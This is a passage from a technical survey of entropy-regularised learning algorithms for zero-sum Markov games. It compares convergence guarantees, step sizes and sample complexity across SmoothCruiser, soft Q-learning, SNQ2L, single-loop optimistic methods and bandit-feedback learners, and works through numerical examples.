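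The algorithm of Grill and colleagues, SmoothCruiser, avoids most of these calls. Let $F$ be the log-sum-exp function and $Q$ the unknown vector of action values in the current state. SmoothCruiser first computes rough estimates $\hat Q$ with an error of order $\sqrt\epsilon$, which takes only about $1/\epsilon$ samples per action. It then replaces $F$ by its linear approximation at $\hat Q$:

$$F(Q) \approx F(\hat Q) + (Q-\hat Q)^\top\nabla F(\hat Q).$$

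The error of this approximation is at most $\|Q-\hat Q\|^2/\tau$, which is of order $\epsilon$. A rough estimate of the action values would therefore be enough to estimate the state's value well, but the formula still contains the unknown $Q$.

Here the gradient helps. $\nabla F(\hat Q)$ is a probability distribution, namely the soft policy for $\hat Q$, and $Q^\top\nabla F(\hat Q)$ is the average action value under that policy. SmoothCruiser draws one action from the policy, simulates one step, and makes one precise recursive estimate of the state it reaches. The result is noisy but has little bias, and averaging removes the noise. Since each level of the recursion works with the square root of the previous precision, the number of recursive calls is about

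$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\times\frac{1}{\epsilon^{1/2}}\times\frac{1}{\epsilon^{1/4}}\times\cdots \le \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}.$$

With the averaging at the top level, this gives about $1/\epsilon^4$ simulator calls, regardless of the number of states. The argument requires a positive temperature because the ordinary maximum has a kink where two actions are equally good, and no linear approximation is accurate there.

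For the unregularised problem, Kearns and colleagues had proved a lower bound of order $(1/\epsilon)^{1/\log(1/\gamma)}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the exponent is about 99.5, compared with 4 for SmoothCruiser. Grill and colleagues point out that the two exponents are for different quantities, because the regularised value can differ from the original one by up to $\tau\log K/(1-\gamma)$ with $K$ actions. This maximum difference is about 23 for ten actions, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

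The improved rate also applies only at very small target errors. SmoothCruiser uses the linear approximation for target errors below $\tau(1-\sqrt\gamma)/K$ and sparse sampling above that threshold. With the same numbers, the threshold is about 0.00005, in a problem where values can exceed 100. Grill and colleagues call the algorithm impractical in most situations, and one NeurIPS (2019) reviewer's main concern was that the paper had no experiments. The algorithm is useful for understanding why smoothing helps a planner, which is that a small error in the estimates no longer changes the policy abruptly when two actions are nearly tied. The paper prints the minimiser's formula with the wrong sign, which matters to anyone implementing the method for games.

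### Two-player soft Q-learning

The earlier paper *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar, 2018) used the closed form for simultaneous moves too. The researchers wanted computer opponents of adjustable strength, because people lose interest in a video game they can't win. They penalise the KL divergence of each player's policy from a uniform reference policy, with inverse temperatures $\beta_\mu$ for the player and $\beta_\nu$ for the opponent, so that $\tau_\mu = 1/\beta_\mu$.

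Changing $\beta_\nu$ from negative to positive turns the zero-sum game into a team game. A large negative value gives a strong adversary, and values closer to zero give a weaker one. At zero, the opponent just follows its reference policy. With a positive value, it maximises the same reward as the player, and does so more effectively as $\beta_\nu$ grows.

The learning rule is a version of Q-learning, which moves a table entry towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For that value, Grau-Moya and colleagues use two nested log-sum-exps:

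$$Q_\mu(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta_\nu}\log\sum_b\rho(b \mid s)\,e^{\beta_\nu Q(s,a,b)}, \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta_\mu}\log\sum_a\rho(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta_\mu Q_\mu(s,a)}.$$

This formula is for an opponent who sees the player's action before replying. Grau-Moya and colleagues correctly prove that the max-min and the min-max of the simultaneous game are equal, but their derivation of the formula lets the opponent choose a separate reply to each action. In matching pennies with $\beta_\mu = 1$ and $\beta_\nu = -1$, the true soft value is 0, but the formula gives −0.434. Eliminating the player first gives +0.434.

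The nested formula also contracts by $\gamma$, so learning still converges to a unique answer, and one cannot tell from convergence that this answer belongs to a different game. Increasing the magnitude of both inverse temperatures does not help, because the formula then approaches $\max_a\min_b Q(s,a,b)$, the value for a player who must announce a single action in advance.

This error matters less for adjusting an opponent's strength than for computing an equilibrium. Grau-Moya and colleagues first tested the method on a 5 × 6 grid, where the player earned 1 for picking up an object and lost 0.02 per move, and the opponent could block the player's path. With $\beta_\mu = 20$, they varied $\beta_\nu$ from −20 to 20, and the player did poorly against strong adversaries and well with partners or weak adversaries. They also estimated an unknown opponent's $\beta_\nu$ from its actions by maximum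 likelihood. From three initial guesses, the estimates converged to the correct values for opponents with $\beta_\nu = 5$ and $\beta_\nu = -10$.

In Pong, a neural network took 13 numbers describing the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, plus the time, and produced a value for each of the 81 pairs of actions. The player with $\beta_\mu = 20$ lost on average to an opponent with $\beta_\nu = -50$ and did well against weak or cooperative ones. In another test, a player with $\beta_\mu$ fixed at 50 was much stronger than an opponent with $\beta_\nu = -20$. When the player instead kept $\beta_\mu$ close to its running estimate of the opponent's strength, the two were evenly matched, with an average reward of about zero.

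### Avoiding a linear program at every step

*Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation* (Guan, Zhang and Tsiotras, 2020) uses the same closed form to speed up a search for the Nash equilibrium itself. The standard algorithm, Minimax-Q, solves a linear program each time it updates a table entry. The paper's algorithm, SNQ2L, mostly replaces the linear program with the soft policies, which take only a few exponentials to compute.

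The algorithm keeps two tables, one of ordinary action values and one of soft action values. It derives policies from the soft table and uses their payoff to update the ordinary table. From time to time it solves the linear programs for all states of the ordinary table and makes the resulting Nash policies the new reference policies.

As the references improve, SNQ2L lowers the inverse temperature, by default from about 20 to 0.1, so $\tau$ rises from 0.05 to 10. The usual way to reduce bias is to lower $\tau$, but raising it works here because the penalty now pulls towards policies that are close to Nash instead of uniform ones. Raising $\tau$ also shrinks the order-of-moves error. In matching pennies with uniform references, the closed form is off by 0.965 at $\tau = 0.05$ and by 0.050 at $\tau = 10$. Guan and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, the version with known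 transitions converges to a Nash equilibrium.

Guan and colleagues tested the learning version on three pursuit games, a small soccer game and a form of rock-paper-scissors that ends when someone wins four rounds in a row. They counted a state as solved only if the learned value and both players' best-response values were close to the true Nash value, which is a stricter test than comparing win rates. In most of the games, SNQ2L solved slightly more states than Minimax-Q and took much less time. Some of the time saved may be due to how they implemented Minimax-Q, since they solved its very small linear programs with a general-purpose Python routine.

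Good initial reference policies saved more time. In the smallest pursuit game, Guan and colleagues started from policies trained on the same grid with more reliable movement, mixed equally with uniform ones. This cut the time to solve 90% of the states from 1,200 to 600 seconds. In the largest game, the time to solve 80% fell from two hours to one. The better starting policies did not shorten the time to full convergence.

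The two-player soft Q-learning of Grau-Moya and colleagues ran quickly but did not reach a Nash equilibrium in any of the five games, and it failed completely in rock-paper-scissors. Guan and colleagues blame the fixed regularisation, but that can't be the whole explanation with uniform reference policies. In rock-paper-scissors, as in matching pennies, uniform play is then the QRE at every temperature and the soft value equals the Nash value, so an algorithm that correctly computed the simultaneous-move soft value would have passed the test. The nested formula gives the wrong value even when the policies are right, which is enough to cause the failure.

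## Updating policies and values together across many states

The nested method of Cen, Wei and Chi solves every state's table almost completely before it changes any value. The trainer has to fix the number of inner iterations in advance, and both players must switch between the loops at the same time. It is easier to run a single loop that changes each policy and value estimate a little in every iteration.

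In *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022) look for a single-loop method in which both players follow the same rule at the same speed and the last iterate converges. They want the players to learn symmetrically because a faster opponent can exploit a slow learner during training, and because methods with unequal speeds usually guarantee a good policy for only one player. They want the last iterate to converge so that agents can use the policies they train with.

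### Learning from a table that moves

The repeating game from the previous section shows the difficulty. If both players choose their first action, the maximiser receives 2 and they play again, so the top-left entry of the table is $2 + 0.5V$. Suppose the players set $V$ to whatever their current policies would earn. Early in training, both may favour their first action. If they always chose it, the state and the entry would both be worth 4, although the entry's correct value is about 2.1. Without entropy, each player chooses the first action 29% of the time in the equilibrium of the wrong table, compared with 39% in the true equilibrium. The players start learning the 29% policy, the payoff falls, and the table changes again.

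In a game with many states, each state's payoff table depends on the values of later states, so policy changes in those states also change the table. Updating the values more slowly keeps the tables steadier, but it also makes errors in them last longer.

### The single-loop update

The method of Cen and colleagues runs the optimistic update in every state, with the current table $Q_t(s)$ in place of a fixed payoff table. Each player again keeps a main policy and a predicted one. An iteration starts with the predictions:

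$$\bar\mu_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \mu_t(a \mid s)^{1-\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta[Q_t(s)\bar\nu_t(s)]_a}.$$

The minimiser does the same with the sign of the payoffs reversed. Next, the players recompute the tables from the current value estimates, and mix the payoff of the predicted policies into those estimates at a rate $\alpha$:

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a,b)\,V_t(s'),$$

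$$V_{t+1}(s) = (1-\alpha)V_t(s) + \alpha\big[\bar\mu_{t+1}^\top Q_{t+1}\bar\nu_{t+1} + \tau\mathcal{H}(\bar\mu_{t+1}) - \tau\mathcal{H}(\bar\nu_{t+1})\big],$$

where all policies and tables in the bracket are those of state $s$. The iteration ends with the main policies, which use the new tables and the new predictions:

$$\mu_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \mu_t(a \mid s)^{1-\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta[Q_{t+1}(s)\bar\nu_{t+1}(s)]_a}.$$

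The main novelty is the choice $\alpha = \eta\tau$. Since $\tau$ is below 1, the values move more slowly than the policies. The choice also means that past payoffs lose the same fraction of their weight, $\eta\tau$ per iteration, in both the policy update and the value estimate.

If the policies solved every table exactly, each iteration would multiply the largest value error by at most $1-(1-\gamma)\eta\tau$. Over $1/(\eta\tau)$ iterations, these factors multiply to about $e^{-(1-\gamma)}$, which is close to $\gamma$ when $\gamma$ is near 1. That many iterations would therefore shrink the error bound about as much as one full pass of soft value iteration.

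The slow value estimate comes from an unregularised method that Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues published in 2021. Their mixing rate falls roughly as $1/t$, so the value error can shrink only as a power of $t$, whereas a constant rate allows it to shrink exponentially.

### How the two errors affect each other

The proof follows two errors at once. Let $D_t$ be the KL divergence of the main policies from the QRE, $E_t$ the error in the tables, and $M_t$ the KL divergence between successive predicted policies, which measures how far play moved in one iteration. Leaving out smaller terms, the policy error satisfies

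$$D_{t+1} \le (1-\eta\tau)D_t + 2\eta E_{t+1} - M_{t+1}.$$

This bound on the remaining error combines the contraction from the matrix game with a penalty for learning from an inaccurate table of values. The last term lowers the bound more when the policies have moved further.

The second recursion bounds the table error by an average of past table errors, multiplied by $(1+\gamma)/2$, plus a term for how much the policies have been moving. The bound does not include the distance $D_t$ between the policies and the QRE. Policies far from equilibrium can still produce accurate values, for the same reason that time-averaged play approaches equilibrium in a matrix game. The value estimate is a weighted average of past payoffs, and the optimistic update keeps both players' regret low under the same weights. Setting $\alpha = \eta\tau$ makes the two sets of weights match, which is required for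 this argument.

Movement therefore raises the table error, which raises the policy error, but movement also lowers the bound on the policy error directly. After summing over iterations, Cen and colleagues find that the harmful effect is at most $31{,}250\,\eta C/(1-\gamma)^3$ times the movement, while the helpful one is just under 1 times the movement. The harmful effect is the smaller one if

$$\eta \le \frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{32{,}000\,C}.$$

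The concentrability coefficient $C$ compares a state's probability when the players steer towards it with its probability at the start. In a game with $n$ states and a uniformly random starting state, $C$ is at most $n$. If the next state is also uniformly random whatever the players do, $C$ is 1.

### The discounted theorem and its step size

Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that $\tau$ is at most 1 and at most $1/(\log|\mathcal{A}|+\log|\mathcal{B}|)$. With $\alpha = \eta\tau$ and $\eta \le (1-\gamma)^3/(32{,}000\,n)$, Cen and colleagues prove that the average KL divergence from the QRE over all states is at most

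$$\frac{3000}{(1-\gamma)^2\tau}\Big(1-\frac{(1-\gamma)\eta\tau}{4}\Big)^t.$$

The exploitability in the regularised game and the error in the action values shrink at the same linear rate, which is within a factor of four of the ideal rate above. With the largest permitted step size, finding an accurate approximation of the QRE takes on the order of $n/((1-\gamma)^4\tau)$ iterations, up to logarithmic factors. Setting $\tau$ in proportion to the target exploitability $\epsilon$ gives an approximate Nash equilibrium after about $n/((1-\gamma)^5\epsilon)$ iterations.

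The permitted step size is far too small to use. With 100 states and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is about $3 \times 10^{-13}$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the bound halves every 9 quadrillion iterations. Guaranteeing every action value to within 0.2 takes about $7 \times 10^{17}$ iterations, whereas the nested method's bound was 29 million for a game with 20 actions per player and the same $\gamma$ and $\tau$. The theorem establishes that a symmetric single loop converges at a linear rate, but it doesn't help in choosing a step size. Cen and colleagues note that the factor $n$ is a worst case and leave open whether larger steps are safe when the trainer knows nothing about the structure of the game. Their paper has no experiments to show how large a step works.

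Much larger steps work near the QRE. Value errors still disturb the policies there, but policy errors affect the values only to second order, so the feedback between the two disappears. Each iteration multiplies the value errors by at most $1-(1-\gamma)\eta\tau$. The policies in each state behave as in a matrix game with a fixed table, where the optimistic update converges for step sizes up to about $1/(4L)$. In the example with 20 actions, $L$ is at most 130, which allows a step size of 0.0019, about six billion times the theorem's limit.

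In the repeating game at $\tau = 1$ with $\eta = 0.1$, a linear approximation around the QRE predicts that each iteration multiplies value errors by 0.909 and policy errors by 0.891, so the remaining error halves about every seven iterations. This calculation does not show that policies that start uniform get close to the QRE. It is sensible to start with a step size near the matrix-game limit, monitor exploitability, and reduce the step size if exploitability does not fall.

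### Games with a fixed number of steps

The theorem is much more practical for games that last exactly $H$ steps. Each player then has a separate policy for every step, and the permitted step size is $1/(8H)$, regardless of the number of states. Finding an approximate QRE takes on the order of $H^2/\tau$ iterations, and finding an approximate Nash equilibrium takes on the order of $H^3/\epsilon$, again up to logarithmic factors.

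The improvement comes from the order in which the tables settle. Nothing follows the last step, so its tables contain only rewards and never change, and its policies converge as in a matrix game. The values of the last step then settle, so the tables one step earlier settle too, and so on back to the first step. The guarantee for each step begins $\log H/(\eta\tau)$ iterations after the guarantee for the step after it.

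For $H = 100$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the largest step size is 0.00125. The guarantee for the first step begins after about 3.6 million iterations, and it ensures action values accurate to within 0.2 after about 17 million. This is still slow, but in the same range as the nested method's bound.

This result applies to a discounted game if the trainer cuts the game off after $H$ steps, which changes the exploitability of any pair of policies by at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 688 steps bring this bound below 0.1. But each player must then store 688 policies for every state instead of one.

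### Comparing the guarantees

The table shows how many iterations different methods need to reach exploitability $\epsilon$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. $n$ is the number of states, $m$ is the two players' total number of actions, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the game. The two-speed policy gradient method is from Daskalakis and colleagues, and the optimistic gradient method is from Wei and colleagues.

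| Method | Iterations | One loop | Symmetric players | Last iterate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested loops with entropy | $1/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon)$ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two-speed policy gradient, unregularised | Polynomial | Yes | No | No |
| Optimistic gradient, unregularised, average over training | $n^3/((1-\gamma)^9\epsilon^2)$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Optimistic gradient, unregularised, final policies | $n^5 m^{1/2}/((1-\gamma)^{16}c^4\epsilon^2)$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
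| Single loop with entropy | $n/((1-\gamma)^5\epsilon)$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single loop with entropy, $H$ steps | $H^3/\epsilon$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For 100 states and $\gamma = 0.99$, the single loop's bound is proportional to $10^{12}/\epsilon$ and the optimistic gradient method's average bound to $10^{24}/\epsilon^2$. The nested method's bound is proportional to $10^6/\epsilon$, so using a single loop greatly weakens the guarantee. The constant $c$ also matters, because such constants can be exponentially small in the size of the game. The regularised gradient method of Zeng and colleagues also has one loop and a last-iterate guarantee, but it needs unequal speeds and on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ iterations.

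The two-speed result of Daskalakis and colleagues addresses a harder problem than the results in the other rows, because players learn from their own sampled play, while the other results assume exact knowledge of the game. However, the players must agree in advance on who learns slowly, and the paper leaves open whether policy-gradient learners can succeed without this agreement.

### Sharing entropies

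Cen and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that their single-loop method requires the players to communicate, because the value update contains both players' entropies. The maximiser can compute the average payoff from the expected payoffs of its actions, and its own entropy from its policy, but not the minimiser's entropy. Each player must therefore send one number per state to the other in every iteration. Cen and colleagues ask whether value learning could leave the entropies out.

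In discounted games, leaving out the entropy terms would change the target equilibrium to the agent QRE. The method would also lose the contraction that makes value iteration converge. For example, suppose only one player has a choice in a state, between actions worth 1 and −1, at $\tau = 1$. If errors change these values to $1+\delta$ and $-1-\delta$, for a small $\delta$, the logit policy's average payoff rises by about $1.18\,\delta$, because the policy also shifts towards the better action. The soft value, which includes the entropy term, would rise by only about $0.76\,\delta$. Without the entropy terms, value errors could therefore grow from one pass to the next when the discount factor is above about 0.85.

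In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Zhang (2026) avoids the exchange with a method for sampled play that estimates values from rewards alone. The method replaces entropy with a different penalty, which shrinks as the value estimates improve.

### Networks of more than two players

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) extends the single loop to three or more players. The players form a network, and each player's reward is the sum of its rewards from separate interactions with its neighbours. All players' rewards must sum to zero, but two neighbours may both gain from their interaction if others lose.

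The model also allows only players linked to everyone else to influence the next state. A random draw picks one of these players, whose action then determines the transition probabilities. This restriction allows each player's action values to be split into one table per neighbour. As with two players, each state's game has a unique QRE, even if it has many Nash equilibria.

The algorithm uses the same optimistic update and mixing rate $\eta\tau$. With $N$ players, at most $A$ actions each and $H$ steps, the last iterate reaches exploitability $\epsilon$, here the largest gain available to any one player, after about $N^2H^3\log A/\epsilon$ iterations. The dependence on $H$ and $\epsilon$ matches the two-player rate of Cen and colleagues, which Ma uses as the benchmark. Ma calls the result near-optimal but compares it with the best known rate for value iteration, so a better method could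 still exist.

The result covers only games with a fixed number of steps. In the discounted version, finding stationary equilibria is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of fixed-point problems with no known efficient algorithm.

Ma's algorithm leaves entropy out of the values. This does no serious harm when the game has a fixed number of steps, because the proof works backwards from the last step and needs no contraction. Errors can grow at every step, but the iteration count depends only logarithmically on their combined growth. However, the algorithm does not reduce communication between the players, who all know the rules of the game and publish their complete policies at every iteration.

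In experiments on ten random games with three players, five steps, two states and two actions, the single loop reached about the same exploitability as a nested method. Lower temperatures gave better policies and took proportionally longer, consistent with the theorem. The speed comparison favours the single loop because Ma counts one of its iterations, which updates all ten state-step pairs, as equal to a nested update of one pair. With the reported budgets, the single loop did ten times as many table updates.

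### Games without state values

All these methods need a value for every state, but some objectives do not define one. For example, a patrol robot may have to cover an area evenly while an opponent tries to prevent it. The value of visiting one corner depends on how often the robot goes there during the rest of the run, so the corner has no fixed value.

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) studies Markov games in which each player's payoff is a concave function of its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Ordinary zero-sum Markov games are the special case in which the function is linear.

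Players can follow the gradient of the whole objective without using state values. Kalogiannis and colleagues stabilise this by subtracting a multiple of $\|\lambda\|^2$ from the objective, where $\lambda$ is one player's occupancy measure. The payoff is concave in $\lambda$, though generally not in the policy, so the quadratic term gives this player a single best response. This response also changes smoothly with the opponent's policy, which prevents the sudden jumps that can start a cycle. The method does not use the Shannon entropy of the policy.

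The first version updates one player many times for each update of the other and needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-5.5}$ iterations. The second version alternates single updates and needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-6}$ iterations. Halving the target error therefore multiplies the iterations by about 45 in the first version and 64 in the second, compared with about 2 for the entropy-regularised single loop in ordinary games. Both guarantees are for the best policies found during training, so the trainer has to evaluate policies along the way. If the payoffs are already strongly concave in the occupancy measures, the number of iterations grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

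Kalogiannis and colleagues tested both versions on repeated rock-paper-scissors in which players remember the previous round and have a fourth, inferior action. Exploitability fell, then levelled off above zero because of the regularisation. Stronger regularisation sped up convergence but left a larger error. Updating the first player more times for each update of the other made exploitability fall more steadily.

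### Whether the guarantees need regularisation

Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026) argue in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* that players can find approximate Nash equilibria with a polynomial amount of data and no regularisation, even in two-player zero-sum Markov games. They cite the two-speed result of Daskalakis and colleagues.

The claim by Barakat and colleagues is correct, but their theorems add little support for it in zero-sum games because the convergence rates they prove are for potential games. Gradient steps in a potential game climb the shared potential function, so the cycling that regularisation is meant to stop does not arise. For zero-sum games with general payoffs, they say only that they believe a similar proof is possible. They expect it to cover one player and to give a worse rate than that of Kalogiannis and colleagues, whose methods require players to take turns.

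The optimistic gradient method is better evidence for their position. It treats both players alike, leaves the reward unregularised, and has a polynomial bound on the average exploitability during training. In games with $H$ steps, Runyu Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that its averaged policies can reach exploitability $\epsilon$ after about $H^4/\epsilon$ iterations. This bound is only a factor of $H$ worse than the one for the entropy-regularised single loop.

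The case for regularisation is stronger for the last iterate. The optimistic gradient method's last-iterate bound contains the constant $c$, which can make the bound useless, while the entropy-regularised bound does not. Setting $\tau = 0$ in the single loop does not work, because the mixing rate $\eta\tau$ also becomes zero and the values never change. Choosing another mixing rate would not fix the policy update, because the slow two-by-two examples of Cai, Kroer and colleagues are Markov games with one state.

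Regularisers other than Shannon entropy can also work. Zhang uses a log barrier, which penalises small probabilities more heavily than Shannon entropy does, and proves that the exploitability of the current policies falls as $t^{-1/4}$ after $t$ rounds of sampled play. The slow examples apply to rules that never discount old payoffs, so they do not rule out every unregularised method. It remains open whether a symmetric single loop without regularisation can match the $1/\epsilon$ last-iterate rate in Markov games.

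## Learning from sampled play, and what entropy does for exploration

The update rules described so far require the expected payoff of every action against the opponent's current policy. A learner in self-play rarely has this information. It usually receives only bandit feedback, meaning that after each step it observes its action, its reward and the next state, but not what its other actions would have earned.

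Researchers often say that entropy regularisation helps here because it encourages exploration, a word that covers three separate effects. The entropy term keeps every action in use, so the learner can estimate each action's payoff. It makes the policy change gradually when those estimates change. It also makes a player's next move harder to predict.

### Estimating the payoffs of rare actions

Importance weighting is a common way to handle the missing payoffs. The learner divides its reward by the probability of the action it took and records zero for the other actions. An action with probability $p$ then gets $1/p$ times its reward in a fraction $p$ of the rounds, so the estimate is correct on average, but its variance grows as $p$ shrinks.

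If one action always has payoff 2 and another always has payoff 1, the logit policy plays the worse action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{1/\tau})$. The estimate of that action's payoff has variance $(1-p)/p = e^{1/\tau}$.

| $\tau$ | Probability of the worse action | Estimate when played | Variance | Rounds for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 3.7 | 2.7 | 272 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 22,027 | 22,026 | 2.2 million |

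Subtracting the state's estimated value from the reward before dividing, as Zhang does, lowers the variance at $\tau = 1$ from 2.7 to about 1.5. It makes no difference at $\tau = 0.1$, because the state's value is almost exactly 2 and subtracting it only changes the worse action's reward from 1 to −1.

The entropy term therefore provides useful exploration only at high temperatures, while a good approximation of a Nash equilibrium needs a low temperature. Most methods with guarantees for the original game therefore don't rely on the entropy term alone. One option is to play uniformly at random some of the time. With two actions, doing this in 10% of rounds gives each action a probability $p$ of at least 5%, so dividing a reward by $p$ multiplies it by at most 20. Another is to divide by $p + \beta$ instead of $p$, for a small $\beta$, which caps the estimate but biases it towards zero.

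A third option is a log barrier, which replaces $\tau\mathcal{H}(\mu)$ with $\tau\sum_a \log\mu(a)$. In the example, the worse action then has probability 38% at $\tau = 1$ and 9% at $\tau = 0.1$, because its probability falls roughly in proportion to $\tau$ rather than exponentially in $1/\tau$. But the log barrier introduces a larger bias. In a matrix game with 100 actions per player, the bound on exploitability is about $200\,\tau$ with the log barrier and $9.2\,\tau$ with Shannon entropy.

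### Small errors and smooth responses

Estimated payoffs are always somewhat wrong. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies chooses by flipping a fair coin, but the learner overestimates the payoff of heads, relative to tails, by 0.02. The learner's exact best response to the estimates is to play heads every time, and an opponent who notices can win every round. The logit response at $\tau = 0.1$ plays heads 55% of the time, and the opponent can win at most 0.1 per round on average.

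In the regularised game, the loss from such errors is quadratic. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, show this using the formula from earlier, by which a policy $\mu$ earns $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \mu^\dagger)$ less than the best response $\mu^\dagger$. If two logit policies come from payoffs that differ by at most $\delta$, the KL divergence between them is at most $\delta^2/(2\tau^2)$. A player whose payoff estimates are off by at most $\delta$ therefore loses at most

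$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\tau}.$$

In the original game, a player who picks the action with the highest estimate can lose up to $2\delta$, which is 0.2 when $\delta = 0.1$. For the same $\delta$, the bound on the regularised loss is 0.005 at $\tau = 1$, but at $\tau = 0.01$ it is 0.5, which is larger than 0.2. Smoothing reduces the effect of an error only if the error is small compared with the temperature.

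### Keeping moves unpredictable

A deterministic learner in matching pennies loses every round to an opponent who can predict its moves. The better of always-heads and always-tails would at least have broken even, so the learner's regret is at least 1 per round. Randomising avoids this. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) proves that its entropy-regularised learner for matrix games has average regret of order $t^{-1/8}$ after $t$ rounds, even against an arbitrary opponent. The best bandit algorithms achieve $t^{-1/2}$, but the paper cites a result that some algorithms with this optimal regret do not converge in the last iterate.

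A policy with more entropy can still be easier to exploit. In the lopsided game from earlier, the maximiser's QRE policy at $\tau = 1$ is more random than its Nash policy but more exploitable. A player with a Nash policy can reveal the policy and only has to keep its sampled actions secret.

### Learning a matrix game from one's own payoffs

One of the simplest sample-based rules is a descendant of smoothed fictitious play, in which players respond softly to their opponent's past behaviour. Each player keeps a running estimate $q(a)$ of each action's payoff. After playing $a$ and receiving reward $r$, it updates

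$$q(a) \leftarrow q(a) + \alpha\,(r - q(a)), \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + \beta\,(\sigma_\tau(q) - \mu),$$

where $\sigma_\tau(q)$ is the logit policy for the estimates. The policy step $\beta$ has to be much smaller than $\alpha$, so that the opponent's policy hardly changes while the player estimates payoffs against it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that this rule needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ samples to reach error $\epsilon$, "up to a smoothing bias". In an extended version, *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024), they state that this rate applies to the regularised equilibrium, but that the bound for a Nash equilibrium of the original game grows exponentially in $1/\epsilon$.

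The exponential comes from rare actions. With $m$ actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1, the proof guarantees each action only a probability of at least $1/(1+(m-1)e^{2/\tau})$. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ must be smaller than a multiple of the cube of this bound. With two actions, the largest permitted ratio is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ at $\tau = 1$ and $3 \times 10^{-29}$ at $\tau = 0.1$. The sample bound contains the inverse square of this ratio. These are worst-case figures, but they show that a $1/\epsilon$ rate can mean little if its constant depends on the temperature.

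Zaiwei Chen and colleagues fix the problem by mixing a fraction $\tau$ of uniform play into the logit response. The bound on exploitability in the original game then has three main terms, of order

$$\tau, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{\alpha}}{\tau^{3/2}}, \qquad \frac{\beta}{\alpha\tau^2}.$$

Keeping all of them below $\epsilon$ requires $\tau$ of order $\epsilon$, $\alpha$ of order $\epsilon^5$, and $\beta$ of order $\epsilon^8$. The policy needs about $1/\beta$ steps to converge, so the rule needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-8}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

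Cai and colleagues reach the same rate with a different rule, a regularised multiplicative update that uses importance-weighted payoffs. They divide each observed payoff by $p + \beta_t$, where $p$ is the probability of the action played, and let both $\beta_t$ and the temperature shrink over time. At the millionth round, the temperature is still 0.18 and $\beta_t$ keeps every payoff estimate at or below 178. The KL divergence from the current regularised equilibrium falls as $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms. Exploitability in the original game is at most on the order of the square root of this divergence plus the temperature, and both terms fall as $t^{-1/8}$.

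It is possible to do better, but not by much. Zhang reports that Côme Fiegel and colleagues proved a lower bound of $t^{-1/4}$ on the last iterate's mean-square convergence when the players learn independently from their own payoffs, and later matched it using a log barrier. Even the best method of this kind therefore needs about 16 times as many rounds to halve the error, whereas the optimistic update with exact payoffs needs only about twice as many iterations.

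### Markov games and the cost of estimating values

With several states, a learner also has to estimate what each state is worth, and its own play determines how much data it gets from each one. *Sample Efficient Stochastic Policy Extragradient Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Game* (Chen, Ma and Zhou, 2022) adapts the nested method of Cen, Wei and Chi to this setting. In each inner iteration, both players hold their policies fixed while they collect a batch of transitions, mixing in a little uniform play. They use the batch to estimate the payoffs of their own actions and make the first half of the predictive update. They then collect another batch for the second half.

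Their first theorem bounds exploitability in the regularised game. The second sets $\tau$ in proportion to the target error and bounds exploitability in the original game, which takes on the order of

$$\frac{t_{\text{mix}}\,m}{\mu_{\min}\,\epsilon^{5.5}(1-\gamma)^{13.5}}$$

samples. Here $m$ is the larger number of actions, $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest long-run share of time that any state gets under any pair of policies, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ measures how quickly play forgets its starting state. The paper describes the players' updates as private, but the players still have to exchange their entropies, as in the single-loop method. The players also have to start and end their batches together.

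The softmax rule of Zaiwei Chen and colleagues needs no such exchange. An inner loop runs the rule with fixed state values, and an outer loop replaces each value with the average of the player's own payoff estimates. The two players' value estimates need not sum to zero, so the game they learn in each state is not exactly zero-sum, and the proof accounts for this discrepancy separately. With uniform play mixed in, the method again needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-8}$ samples for the original game.

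Cen, Chi and colleagues asked whether value learning could leave out the entropies, and Cai and colleagues show that it can. Their learner runs the matrix-game rule in each state it visits and updates that state's value from rewards alone. Leaving out the entropies causes no lasting error, because the temperature falls to zero and the learner is estimating the original minimax values. The last iterate's exploitability in the original game falls slightly more slowly than $t^{-1/9}$.

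The rate is slow because the payoff tables keep changing. Sampled play makes this worse because a rarely visited state's table may change many times between two visits. Zhang therefore keeps the values used in the tables fixed until every state has supplied at least one new transition. Meanwhile, a separate, faster average estimates what the next values should be. Together with the log barrier, this gives a rate of $t^{-1/4}$, the same as in matrix games.

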